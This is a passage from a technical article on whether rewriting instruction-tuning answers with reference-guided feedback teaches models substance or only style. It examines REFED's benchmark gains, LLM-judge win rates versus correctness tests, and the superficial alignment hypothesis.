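# Reference-Guided Rewriting of Answers in Instruction Tuning: Whether Models Learn More Than Style

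## How training answers are rewritten and how the result is scored

Reference-guided rewriting is a way of preparing the examples from which a language model learns to answer instructions. A developer collects instructions and draft answers, chooses some high-quality answers as references, and has a language model (the rewriter) revise the drafts to take on the references' good qualities. In *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback*, Mehri, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this with written notes on what makes each reference answer good, a method they call Reference-Level Feedback. The revised answers tend to explain more, have a clearer layout and a friendlier tone, and include more caveats. The developer then trains another model, the student, on these answers.

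Models trained on rewritten answers win more often when a language model compares their answers with another model's. Researchers disagree about whether these models have become correct more often or have learned a writing style that judges prefer. The usual scores do not distinguish well between the two.

### What the student trains on

A student usually starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that nothing in this pretraining data is labeled true or false. A base model continues text fluently, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), teaches it to answer. The student trains on pairs of an instruction and a target answer, and learns to reproduce the answer.

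The training procedure works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Write *x* for the instruction and *y*₁ to *y*ₜ for the tokens of the target answer up to position *t*. For an answer of *T* tokens, the quantity that training tries to make small, the loss, is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and *y*₍<ₜ₎ for the part of the answer before position *t*. At each position one takes the probability that the student gives to the token that really comes next, takes its logarithm and flips the sign, and then adds up the results. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Conventional instruction tuning sets the loss on the instruction's own tokens to zero, as *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) explains,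 so the student practices writing answers and not questions.

The formula doesn't distinguish tokens that state a fact from other tokens. If the target answer reads "It was Oasis, of course", "of course" counts in the sum the same way as "Oasis". Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, give the derivative of the loss with respect to the raw score of each token the student might have produced. It is *p* − 1 for the token in the target answer and *p* for every other token, where *p* is the token's current probability. A training step therefore raises the target token's score and lowers the scores of all other tokens. Those other tokens include good paraphrases, as Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProFit*.

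Ruan and colleagues tested how much of an answer determines whether it is right, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They took correct solutions, swapped one token at a time for each of the model's next two most likely alternatives, and let the model finish from there. A token counted as critical only if every swap led to a wrong final answer. Replacing "calculate" with "determine", for instance, did no harm. Often fewer than 12% of the tokens were critical. Training on those alone brought Qwen2.5-7B to an average of 59.2% on eleven math benchmarks, compared with 52.8% for ordinary SFT. The gain varied considerably between models and was only half a point on Llama 3.1 8B.

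The imbalance is greater in legal text. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, measured how the loss is distributed when a model trains on questions about housing law. Citation strings accounted for 81% of the total weight, and the answers the model was supposed to learn accounted for 5%.

Although every token has equal weight in the sum, less probable target tokens produce larger corrections to the model. Liu and colleagues had a language model sort the tokens of reference answers into core reasoning and interchangeable wording, then measured how probable a base model found each token. Most of the improbable tokens were interchangeable wording. This suggests that unfamiliar phrasing can affect the student more than the reasoning does. Their remedy, which ignores improbable tokens, beat ordinary SFT on average for all five models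 they tried.

The same remedy should fail when the answer contains a fact the student was never trained on, because the student will then assign that fact a low probability. Heimann and Jacob's results are consistent with this. Their models did no better on the housing questions than before training when a related method reduced the loss on improbable tokens, but improved considerably when answers, citations and prose were given equal shares of the loss. So a token's probability is a fair guide to its importance only when the student already has the relevant knowledge.

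### Style and substance in one rewritten answer

An answer's substance is its claims and steps, and whether they are right. Its style is its wording, layout, tone and length, to the extent that these can change without altering the claims or steps.

Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) draw a similar line in *SCAR* with the term "linguistic form", which covers tone, sentence structure, function words and layout, and which they describe as mostly independent of meaning. They also count how surprising an answer's ideas are as style, such as when it recommends an odd sorting algorithm over a standard one. Under the definitions above that is substance, and some of the disagreement over "style" comes from this difference in usage. In one of their examples, the question is why FIFA opposed instant replay in football. A human answered that uncertainty belongs to the game, that football is global and that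 play seldom stops. When GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote that answer, it changed mainly the style, keeping the reasons and smoothing the prose. When it answered from scratch, it also changed the substance by introducing a different reason, that replay would require significant changes to the rules.

Rewriters do not always stay so clearly on one side. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses this question as an illustration: which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club? The answer is Oasis. Here are four invented rewrites of that answer.

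| Kind of rewrite | Rewritten answer | Change in style | New claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | **Band:** Oasis. **Venue:** the Boardwalk. | Labels, bold type | None; the venue was in the question |
| Warmer tone | Great question! That was Oasis. | Greeting, exclamation mark | None about the band |
| Added explanation | It was Oasis. The band formed in Manchester in 1991 and played the Boardwalk, a club in the same city, that August. | Full sentences, greater length | Where and when the band formed, where the club stood, the month of the gig |
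| Added caveats | It was probably Oasis, though some of the members had earlier played together as the Rain. | Hedged phrasing, greater length | Less certainty about the answer; an earlier band |

The layout and the greeting are almost purely style, but the explanation adds claims that could be false even though "Oasis" is correct. If the rewriter had given the year as 1989, the new answer would contain an error that the draft did not, and a test that checks only for the band's name would miss it. If the added claims are true and new to the student, it can learn them. But it may also learn only the habit of following every answer with a few sentences of background, and make up that background when it lacks the facts. The explanation matters even more in a math problem, because the final number depends on the steps.

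Caveats are even harder to classify as style or substance. The remark about the Rain is an ordinary factual claim. "Probably" adds no fact about the band, but it changes what the answer asserts by making the claim less certain. The student model has learned something of substance from the word if it hedges mostly on questions it tends to get wrong, rather than just a habit of hedging everywhere. Checking this takes more than one answer.

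Heimann and Jacob class the legal citation as scaffolding around the answer, but it also carries content, because it is a claim about which statute applies. When they removed citations and prose from the loss and trained on the bare answer, the model learned the answers about as well as under their balanced method. However, it picked out the right citation only 38% of the time, compared with 98% under the balanced method.

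Researchers can still separate style from substance on purpose. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) told a language model to make answers terser or more sarcastic without changing or removing any factual claim. For contrast, they edited the answers by hand to make one important fact in each wrong. Such an experiment shows the effect of style more clearly than a comparison of two training sets that differ in explanation, tone and caveats all at once.

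### What "teaching substance" can mean

The claim that rewritten answers teach substance could mean three things, each of which calls for different evidence. The student might gain new knowledge, such as where Oasis first played. It might make better use of knowledge it already had. Or it might change in what it asserts, agrees to or refuses.

Calderon and colleagues distinguish facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but has trouble recalling. To test whether a fact is stored, they show the model the Wikipedia passage leading up to it and ask the model to complete the statement or answer a question about the fact. If most of its responses are correct, they count the fact as stored. To count as knowing the fact, the model must also answer four questions without the passage, in two phrasings and in both directions. Direction matters because a model may be able to say where Oasis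 played its first gig but fail when asked who played their first gig at the Boardwalk.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of 2,150 facts but failed to recall 25–33% when they answered without reasoning first. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not produce directly. A student model could therefore become much more accurate without learning any new facts. However, the tested models were very large, and the facts came from Wikipedia, which developers are especially likely to include in pretraining. Smaller models store less, so missing knowledge will cause a larger share of the errors in a student of eight billion parameters, a common size in this research.

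Willingness to assert can change while accuracy hardly moves. OpenAI gives figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

Accuracy is slightly higher for o4-mini than for gpt-5-thinking-mini, but o4-mini also gave nearly three times as many wrong answers because it almost never declined to answer. On the questions each model attempted, gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 46% of the time and o4-mini 24%. The models may well differ in knowledge too, so the comparison does not isolate willingness to answer, but it does show that models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they give wrong answers.

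Training can shift this disposition by accident. Heimann and Jacob fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K's worked solutions. Its accuracy on math problems rose from 58% to 68%, but its refusals of harmful requests fell from 95.5% to 81%, even though the math solutions had nothing to do with refusals. A Llama model of similar size kept its refusals under the same training, so the drift is not inevitable.

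### Win rates and correctness benchmarks

A correctness benchmark compares each answer with a known right answer, or runs the student's code to see whether it works. Accuracy is the share of answers that pass. A language model may still do the marking. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a ChatGPT classifier compares the student's answer with the true one and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Because the classifier has an answer key, its job is much narrower than deciding which of two essays is better.

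Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer, so developers score the answers with an LLM judge, a language model that chooses between two answers to the same instruction. One answer comes from the tested model and the other from a fixed baseline model. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins or, if the judge gives probabilities, the average probability that it wins. For example, if the judge gives the tested model a 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 probability of winning on three instructions, its win rate is 60%. The baseline scores 50% against itself.

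*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval, a test that gives the same 805 instructions to the tested model and to a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. The instructions are typical of what people asked an early demonstration chatbot. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo then gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer to the baseline's. A later version adjusts the win rate for differences in length.

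*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Arena-Hard, which uses 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. The judge writes its own solution first, then rates its preference between two answers on a five-point scale. It does this twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time, in case their position affects the rating.

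Readers need to know the baseline and judge to interpret a win rate. According to *JudgeArena* (2026), the original Arena-Hard used GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, as its baseline and a preview of GPT-4 Turbo as its judge. Version 2.0, which *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examines, uses the stronger o3-mini as its baseline and either GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 as its judge, so a score of 30% on one version is not equivalent to 30% on the other.

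Now suppose that two students differ only in whether they trained on the draft answers or on the rewritten ones. The numbers are invented.

| Student trained on | Win rate against a fixed baseline | Accuracy on 1,000 factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Draft answers | 20% | 41% |
| Rewritten answers | 34% | 41% |

The rewriting may have taught only style, but the table cannot establish that. The instructions used to measure the win rate might ask for code or advice, and the student might have improved at those while the benchmark's questions were about bands. Real scores do diverge in roughly this way. Feuer and colleagues compared the rankings of eight leading models and found a correlation of 0.94 between LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. Arena-Hard's correlations with them were only 0.51 and 0.40. Eight models is a small sample, and a weak correlation does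 not show which score to trust.

The student could also have started guessing more or less often without changing its accuracy, which stayed flat. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a current test of factual recall, reports accuracy and hallucination rate separately, partly for this reason. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate.

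## Reference-Level Feedback: the method and its reported gains

Mehri and colleagues take their references from LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions and answers that its makers wrote by hand or picked from community forums for quality and variety. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, uses these references to write all the training data, a set of 10,000 new instruction–answer pairs called REFED that cost less than $20 to make. After training on REFED, a model with eight billion parameters nearly doubled its win rate on AlpacaEval. It is harder to establish how much of that gain comes from the references.

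### From a reference answer to a revised one

For each reference pair, GPT-4o mini first writes feedback. It lists the subjects the instruction covers and the skills a good answer requires. Then it describes the reference answer's strengths and possible improvements, considering accuracy, depth, organization, tone and how well the answer serves the user.

For each reference, GPT-4o mini next writes ten new instructions in the same subject areas and ten that require the same skills. With 1,000 references, that would make 20,000 instructions, but REFED has only 10,000, and Mehri and colleagues do not explain the reduction in their 2025 version.

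It then drafts an answer to each new instruction. The prompt for the draft includes the reference instruction and its answer as an example, so the reference influences even an unrevised draft.

In the last step, GPT-4o mini revises the draft. It receives the new instruction, the draft and the feedback on the reference answer, along with a warning that the feedback concerns a different question and that only the relevant parts apply. It then lists what is worth keeping in the draft, plans its changes and writes the new version.

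In the usual alternative, which Mehri and colleagues call sample-level feedback, a model criticizes each draft separately. That would take 11,000 rounds of feedback for a set of this size, while their method takes 1,000. But in their method GPT-4o mini writes the feedback before the draft exists, so the feedback cannot address mistakes in the draft. The revision prompt has GPT-4o mini assess the draft's strengths, structure, depth and fit to the instruction, but doesn't tell it to check whether the answer is right.

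### One answer before and after

An example in the paper's appendix shows what this can lead to. In the reference, someone wants to turn a Unix timestamp, which stores a time as a single number, into a readable date in Python. The human answer gives several methods with code. GPT-4o mini praised its structure and its attention to time zones, then suggested explaining when to use each method, explaining what a Unix timestamp is, adopting a more conversational tone, and warning readers that they must install the pytz library.

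One of the new instructions comes from an imaginary user whose timestamps are in milliseconds and whose program stops with a TypeError. The draft answer explains that the function in question expects seconds, divides each timestamp by 1,000, and gives corrected code with the output the user should see. The revised answer keeps all of this, with identical code, and changes only the prose around it.

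| Change in the revised answer | Does it add a claim? |
|---|---|
| Small changes of wording, such as "For instance" in place of "For example" | No |
| A definition: Unix timestamps count seconds from January 1, 1970 | Yes, a true one |
| A suggestion to consider pytz for local times, with a reminder to install it | Yes, also true |
| A friendly closing remark that dates are often tricky and that it pays to choose between universal and local time early | Mostly advice |

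Each addition matches an improvement GPT-4o mini had suggested for the human answer, although the remark about local time also matches a strength it had listed. So in this case GPT-4o mini's rewrite moved the draft toward the model's own suggestions at least as much as toward the human reference.

It also left a serious mistake in place. The code in both versions imports Python's datetime module and calls a function directly on it, but the function belongs to the class of the same name inside the module. Python stops with an AttributeError, so the code never produces the output described in both answers. The diagnosis is also wrong, because passing milliseconds to the function typically puts the year far out of range and causes a ValueError, not the TypeError the user reported.

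A test that ran the code would fail both answers, but a judge looking for clarity and helpfulness could easily prefer the second. A single example, chosen to illustrate the method, is weak evidence of how common such errors are in REFED. But the feedback could not have caught this error, and a student model trained on the revised answer learns the broken code along with the helpful definition.

### Where the gain comes from

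To find out which steps mattered, Mehri and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an already instruction-tuned Meta model, on four different datasets. According to their project page, the first is the seed data with nothing synthetic added.

| Further training | Pairs | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.90% | 23.44% | 21.3% |
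| LIMA seed data | 1,000 | 32.45% | 32.98% | 29.2% |
| New instructions, unrevised answers | 10,000 | 38.99% | 35.34% | 29.8% |
| New instructions, answers revised with per-answer feedback | 10,000 | 42.92% | 41.74% | 30.8% |
| New instructions, answers revised with reference feedback (REFED) | 10,000 | 43.96% | 42.24% | 35.9% |

The length-controlled score on AlpacaEval rose by 21.06 points. The seed data alone accounted for 9.55 points, new instructions with unrevised answers added 6.54, and revision added the remaining 4.97. Most of the gain from revision did not depend on the references, since per-answer feedback was enough for 3.93 points. Longer answers don't explain the overall gain, since the student trained on REFED wrote 1,950 characters on average, down from 2,181 before training.

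On Arena-Hard, the seed data again raised the score substantially, by 7.9 points. The new instructions then added only 0.6 points and per-answer feedback 1.0, but reference feedback added 6.1 over unrevised answers. Support for the method's central claim therefore depends on the benchmark. Whether the feedback comes from a reference or from a critique of the draft hardly matters on AlpacaEval, but on Arena-Hard it seems to matter more than anything except the seed data.

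The AlpacaEval difference, 1.04 points, is too small to rely on. Mehri and colleagues report standard errors of 1.73 and 1.74 for the two students, which reflect how much a score would vary with a different sample of instructions. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{1.73^2 + 1.74^2 - 2\rho \times 1.73 \times 1.74}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two students' results across instructions. If the results were unrelated, this would come to about 2.5 points. They are surely related, because both students answered the same 805 instructions, and a correlation of 0.5 would bring it down to about 1.7. For a gap of 1.04 to reach two standard errors, the usual rough threshold, the correlation would have to be above 0.95. That would be remarkable for two separately trained models.

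The gap of 5.1 points on Arena-Hard is more convincing. Mehri and colleagues give no standard error for it, but with 500 prompts, a score near one third should have a standard error of about two points. The difference between two such scores should have an error of about three points, or less if the results are correlated. The students' answers were almost equally long, at 670 and 642 tokens. Still, each score seems to come from a single training run, and a second run on the same data might have scored a point or two higher or lower.

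Another of their experiments suggests that the revisions were not reliably better than the drafts. GPT-4o mini compared 10,000 drafts with their revisions and rated the revision higher in only about 5,000 pairs, though some of the remaining pairs may have been ties. A student trained on 4,000 of the preferred revisions reached a length-controlled win rate of 42.64%, close to the result for the full set.

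### Differences in size and selection

The comparison between the seed data and the synthetic sets changes both the number of pairs and the source of the answers. The synthetic sets are ten times as large, and their answers were written by GPT-4o mini instead of people. Mehri and colleagues used batches of 128 pairs and up to 15 passes through the data, which means up to about 120 updates to the model for 1,000 pairs and about 1,170 for 10,000. The learning rate was very low, so with fewer updates, the student trained on the seed data may have changed less.

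More data does not help by itself, though. When Mehri and colleagues trained the same Llama model on UltraChat, a synthetic set of 208,000 conversations, its length-controlled win rate fell from 22.90% to 13.57%. Their ablation does not include a clearer test of the instruction feedback, which would have been to train on 10,000 pairs that GPT-4o mini wrote from the LIMA examples without any feedback.

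The way they chose the final version of each student also favors win rates. From the checkpoints saved during training, they kept the one with the best length-controlled win rate on 100 held-out pairs from GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model. They would have passed over a checkpoint that was more accurate but less appealing to a judge. Based on the errors on AlpacaEval, a win rate on 100 instructions is uncertain by about five points, so chance had considerable influence on the choice. This is another reason to give little weight to a one-point gap.

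Every stage used an OpenAI model. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers, GPT-4o supplied the validation pairs, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the benchmark answers. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that model judges may favor longer answers or text like their own.

The comparison with other models gives the best indication of what the headline score does and doesn't measure.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
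|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.90% | 21.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B base model, trained on REFED | 29.63% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on REFED | 43.96% | 35.9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 39.26% | 69.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 40.51% | 60.4% |

On AlpacaEval, the 8B student beats a model from the same family with fifty times as many parameters, but on the harder prompts of Arena-Hard it gets only about half the larger model's score. The AlpacaEval win is therefore poor evidence that the student is more capable. More likely, many AlpacaEval instructions are easy enough for both models to answer adequately, so the result depends on presentation, while on difficult prompts the smaller model makes more mistakes.

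The same reversal appears in the second row, where a base model trained only on REFED beats Meta's own instruction-tuned version on AlpacaEval but clearly loses to it on Arena-Hard. Mistral-7B-Instruct, from another developer, also gained more points on AlpacaEval (from 20.61% to 41.10%) than on Arena-Hard (from 12.6% to 25.0%), although its score roughly doubled on both. REFED still improved every already-tuned student on Arena-Hard, the harder test, and anyone who thinks the change is purely cosmetic would have to explain that as well.

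In their 2025 version, Mehri and colleagues test the students only on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, neither of which is a correctness benchmark. In the abstract of the version published in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, they again give the 43.96% win rate as the main result and mention no test against known answers. The win rates therefore don't show whether training gave the student new knowledge, improved its use of existing knowledge or only changed what it asserts.

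### Experts and web documents as the standard

Other methods replace the reference with something else. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *CoachLM*, used human editors. Seventeen language experts examined 6,000 of the 52,000 pairs in the Alpaca set, which GPT-3.5 had generated. They found faults in 46.8% and rewrote about 2,300, which took 129 working days in all. Liu and colleagues then trained an open model, CoachLM, to turn the original pairs into the experts' versions, and ran the whole Alpaca set through it.

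The experts had backgrounds in translation, proofreading, copywriting and similar work. Safety came first in their scoring scheme. Correctness, relevance, completeness and readability determined the score up to 80 out of 100, and the last 20 points were for richness and warmth, so an entirely correct answer could still have room for improvement. Among the CoachLM revisions that Liu and colleagues show, one adds an explanation to an answer and another corrects an answer that suited its instruction poorly. The added explanation is more like the Oasis rewrite that gives where and when the band formed than the one that adds bold type, so such revisions can change substance as well as style.

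By Liu and colleagues' measure, the share of high-quality pairs rose from 17.7% to 78.9%. Putting only the experts' revisions back into the Alpaca set raised the student's win rates by 8.4% on average, and revising the whole set with CoachLM improved the student's performance by 29.9%. Both gains again come from comparisons on instruction-following tests. CoachLM also made vague instructions clearer, so we cannot attribute the entire gain to better answers.

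Instruction back-and-forth translation, which Thao Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts from web documents. A model reads a passage and writes an instruction that the passage could answer. A second step rewrites the passage into a proper answer to that instruction. Student models trained on the rewritten passages won more comparisons than those trained on answers a model wrote from scratch, so the original text contributed to the gains. Weaker rewriters gave smaller gains, so the results also depended on the rewriter.

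The three methods give the student different things to learn from. In back-and-forth translation, the passage is about the same question as the answer, so the rewriter can pass on facts that a person wrote down. A CoachLM revision can correct or extend an answer within the limits of the coach model's knowledge. In Reference-Level Feedback, the reference answers a different question. A good answer about timestamps can supply advice on what to include in an answer about spreadsheets and how to explain it, but any new facts have to come from GPT-4o mini.

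### Whether rewriting is a way of copying a stronger model

Distillation means training a student model on the output of a stronger one. Training on REFED is distillation, since GPT-4o mini wrote every answer in it. Mehri and colleagues list the dependence on a stronger model as a limitation of their method.

The strength of the model that writes the answers matters. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert argues that synthetic data for post-training only began to work when GPT-4-class models arrived, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 were not reliable enough. Mehri and colleagues' results with other training sets are consistent with this. Training on the unrevised Alpaca pairs from GPT-3.5 lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's AlpacaEval score from 22.90% to 10.80%. The model's answers also shrank to about a quarter of their former length, so weak content may not have been the only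 problem.

Training data written by a strong model can also produce about the same AlpacaEval score without any reference answers. Instruct-SkillMix is a set of 4,000 pairs that GPT-4 wrote around lists of skills, at a cost of about $600. The same Llama model reached 43.31% on AlpacaEval after training on it, within a point of REFED's result. On Arena-Hard it reached only 25.2%, more than ten points behind REFED. Here too, the evidence for using references comes from Arena-Hard, the harder benchmark.

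Distillation can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o mini wrote the answers in all three synthetic sets of the ablation. The strength of the writer therefore doesn't explain the differences between those sets. One possible explanation is that revising a draft in response to feedback may produce a better answer than GPT-4o mini would write on the first try. The student would then learn to produce answers of that quality directly, without the intermediate steps.

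That would also affect how to interpret a claim in the EACL version. Mehri and colleagues write there that synthetic data normally imposes a "quality ceiling", so that a student cannot outperform the model that wrote its training data, and they present the references as a way past it. A student that imitates revised answers could well win more comparisons than its teacher's first drafts would, even without knowing any fact that its teacher doesn't know. The 2025 results do not show whether this happened, because they include no score for GPT-4o mini itself.

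References can also help without giving the student any text to copy. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), the student writes its own answers, judges them with a high-quality reference as a guide, and trains on the result. This worked better than distillation by supervised fine-tuning and the same kind of self-improvement without references. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 73.1% on AlpacaEval and 58.7% on Arena-Hard. These scores can't be compared directly with those of the model trained on REFED, which is a later Llama model and was trained in a different way. They do suggest that a good part of a reference's value lies in helping to tell better answers from worse ones.

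Even when a student copies, it may be copying substance, such as a true definition of Unix timestamps or code that fails. To find out which is more common, researchers would have to check the students' answers for errors and compare them with what the same students could do before training. The paper that introduced the LIMA set argued that a thousand good examples are enough because they teach a model little more than how to present what it already knows.

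## The view that better answers teach only style

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which of many possible formats to use with its users. Alignment here includes both instruction tuning and later training on people's preferences.

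A base model has trained on forum arguments, exam papers, recipes and help pages, and can continue text of any of these kinds. On Zhou and colleagues' account, tuning makes it answer the question about the Boardwalk club as a helpful assistant would, but the name Oasis comes from pretraining. Rewriting the training answers, on this view, gives the student a clearer and more consistent example of the assistant's style, so the student wins more comparisons without gaining any knowledge.

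The hypothesis claims that a model's knowledge and abilities come from pretraining, and that tuning changes only how the model presents them. The first claim could be true even if the second is false. For example, tuning might lead a model to work through a sum where it used to guess. Its arithmetic would still come from pretraining, but it would be right more often, which is more than a change in presentation. Much of the evidence for the hypothesis supports the first claim better than the second.

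### One thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if tuning teaches a format, a small set of examples should be enough. They trained LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit community for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection. The instructions varied widely, but the researchers kept the answers similar in style, for example by discarding Stack Exchange answers written in the first person.

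Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with commercial products available in April 2023 on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model trained on the 52,000 Alpaca pairs.

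A smaller experiment may be stronger evidence for this view. LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no conversations, and the model failed at 15 of 42 turns in ten live conversations. Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and retrained the base model. The new model failed at 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues are hardly enough to teach a model to converse, so the base model presumably had most of the ability already.

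ChatGPT's ratings of a 7B model's answers stayed flat when the number of Stack Exchange training examples increased sixteenfold. Filtering the examples raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale. But the filter removed both poor answers and answers that didn't sound like an assistant's, so it's unclear from this comparison which removal mattered.

All of these results are preferences or ratings. One critic, in the forum post *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, objected that Zhou and colleagues published no benchmark tests and never said what it means to tune a model "sufficiently". A conversation in Zhou and colleagues' paper suggests that such tests might have shown LIMA failing to use stored facts reliably. LIMA first writes, correctly, that Neil Armstrong took the first step on the Moon, but a few turns later, in a story about the landing, it has Buzz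 Aldrin step out before him.

### Imitating ChatGPT

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) did run benchmark tests in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They collected ChatGPT's answers from public sources: about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. They trained GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of this data.

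About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They rated roughly 70% of the imitation answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, and GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends. Gudibande and colleagues write that the quality surprised them at first. They then tested the models on factual questions, multiple-choice exams and programming, and broad imitation did not improve accuracy in any of these areas.

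The table gives the results for Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. ChatGPT itself scored 31%.

| Further training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| ChatGPT's answers on all kinds of subjects | 10% | 15% |
| ChatGPT's answers to 6,000 short factual questions | 22% | 27% |

Training changed style a great deal. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also used one 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation model 81%, close to the 83% for a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. GPT-4 rated 57% of LLaMA's answers as authoritative in tone before training and 98% after. In one printed example about two reinforcement learning methods, ChatGPT and the imitation model both open with an overview, list the differences and close with a summary, but ChatGPT's answer is mostly right and the imitation model's is wrong throughout.

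This is strong evidence that a student model can learn a teacher model's style without its substance, and that people and model judges can miss the difference. It applies most directly to broad training sets like REFED, which cover many subjects but none thoroughly.

ChatGPT's answers did raise accuracy in the last row of the table, but the students may have learned a style of answering rather than new facts. The 6,000 questions were newly generated, so the students are unlikely to have learned many of the tested facts from them. The training answers were also only a few words long, and the benchmark counts an answer as right only if it matches the key exactly. A model that already knew the answer to a baseball question could therefore gain points by learning to reply with only "1988".

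The same scoring rule could penalize a model that has learned to chat. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the declines to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks. The fall from 17% to 10% is therefore weak evidence that LLaMA lost knowledge. The lack of progress in programming is harder to explain this way, because that benchmark scores answers by running the code.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly trains a model to extract knowledge it already has. They recommended building better base models and warned that imitating a more knowledgeable model may train a student to make things up.

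### Where a tuned model departs from its base

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined how tuning changes the choice of each token in an answer. They had Llama-2-7B-chat, a tuned model, answer 1,000 instructions. At each position, they gave the base model the same instruction and the answer so far, and noted how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. The base model ranked this token first in 77.7% of positions and among the top three in 92.2%. Two other pairs of base and tuned models gave similar results.

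The tokens that ranked lower were often words such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", or parts of apologies and safety disclaimers. In an answer about a dog breed, the models agreed on the name "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length. The base model could supply such facts once the answer had begun with "Thank you for asking! The". The two models also differed less as an answer went on.

However, the method gives the base model the tuned model's words at every step, so it tests whether the base model can continue a good answer, but not whether it would have started one or kept to it. The share of changed tokens is also a poor measure of their importance. Ruan and colleagues found that fewer than 12% of tokens often decide whether a math solution is correct. If 8% of a 250-token answer changes, that is 20 tokens, and one of them may be a digit that makes the answer right or wrong.

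Lin and colleagues then tried to make a base model act as an assistant without any tuning. Their prompt, URIAL, is about 1,000 tokens long and contains general instructions and three example answers. The examples typically begin by engaging with the question, then list points in detail and end with a short summary. OpenAI models rated the resulting answers from 1 to 5.

| Base model | With the URIAL prompt | Tuned version |
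|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Llama-2-7B scored only 3.18 when its prompt had examples in a plain style and no general instructions. GPT-4's rating of its factuality rose from 3.14 with a bare template to 4.16 with URIAL, although three examples can't contain the facts needed to answer hundreds of different questions. Either the prompt helped the model use facts it had already learned, or GPT-4 rated good presentation as accuracy, and the ratings can't distinguish between the two. Lin and colleagues also concede that coding, mathematics and work as an agent may still require tuning.

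Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 marks out of ten. The tuned models scored higher in most cases. Llama-3-70B scored 6.40 with URIAL and 8.74 in its tuned version, and most of the difference came from the second turn. But Meta trained the tuned version on far more than a few thousand examples. When they used the same high-quality examples for prompting and for tuning, the first-turn scores were almost identical, although tuning was still clearly better in the second turn.

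They also found that much of URIAL's success came from Lin and colleagues' decoding settings, which always chose the most probable token and penalized repetition. With those settings, Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. This supports the claim about origins, since the base model needed even less help than Lin and colleagues had supposed.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues varied the content of the examples while keeping their style suitable. The scores are for the first turn.

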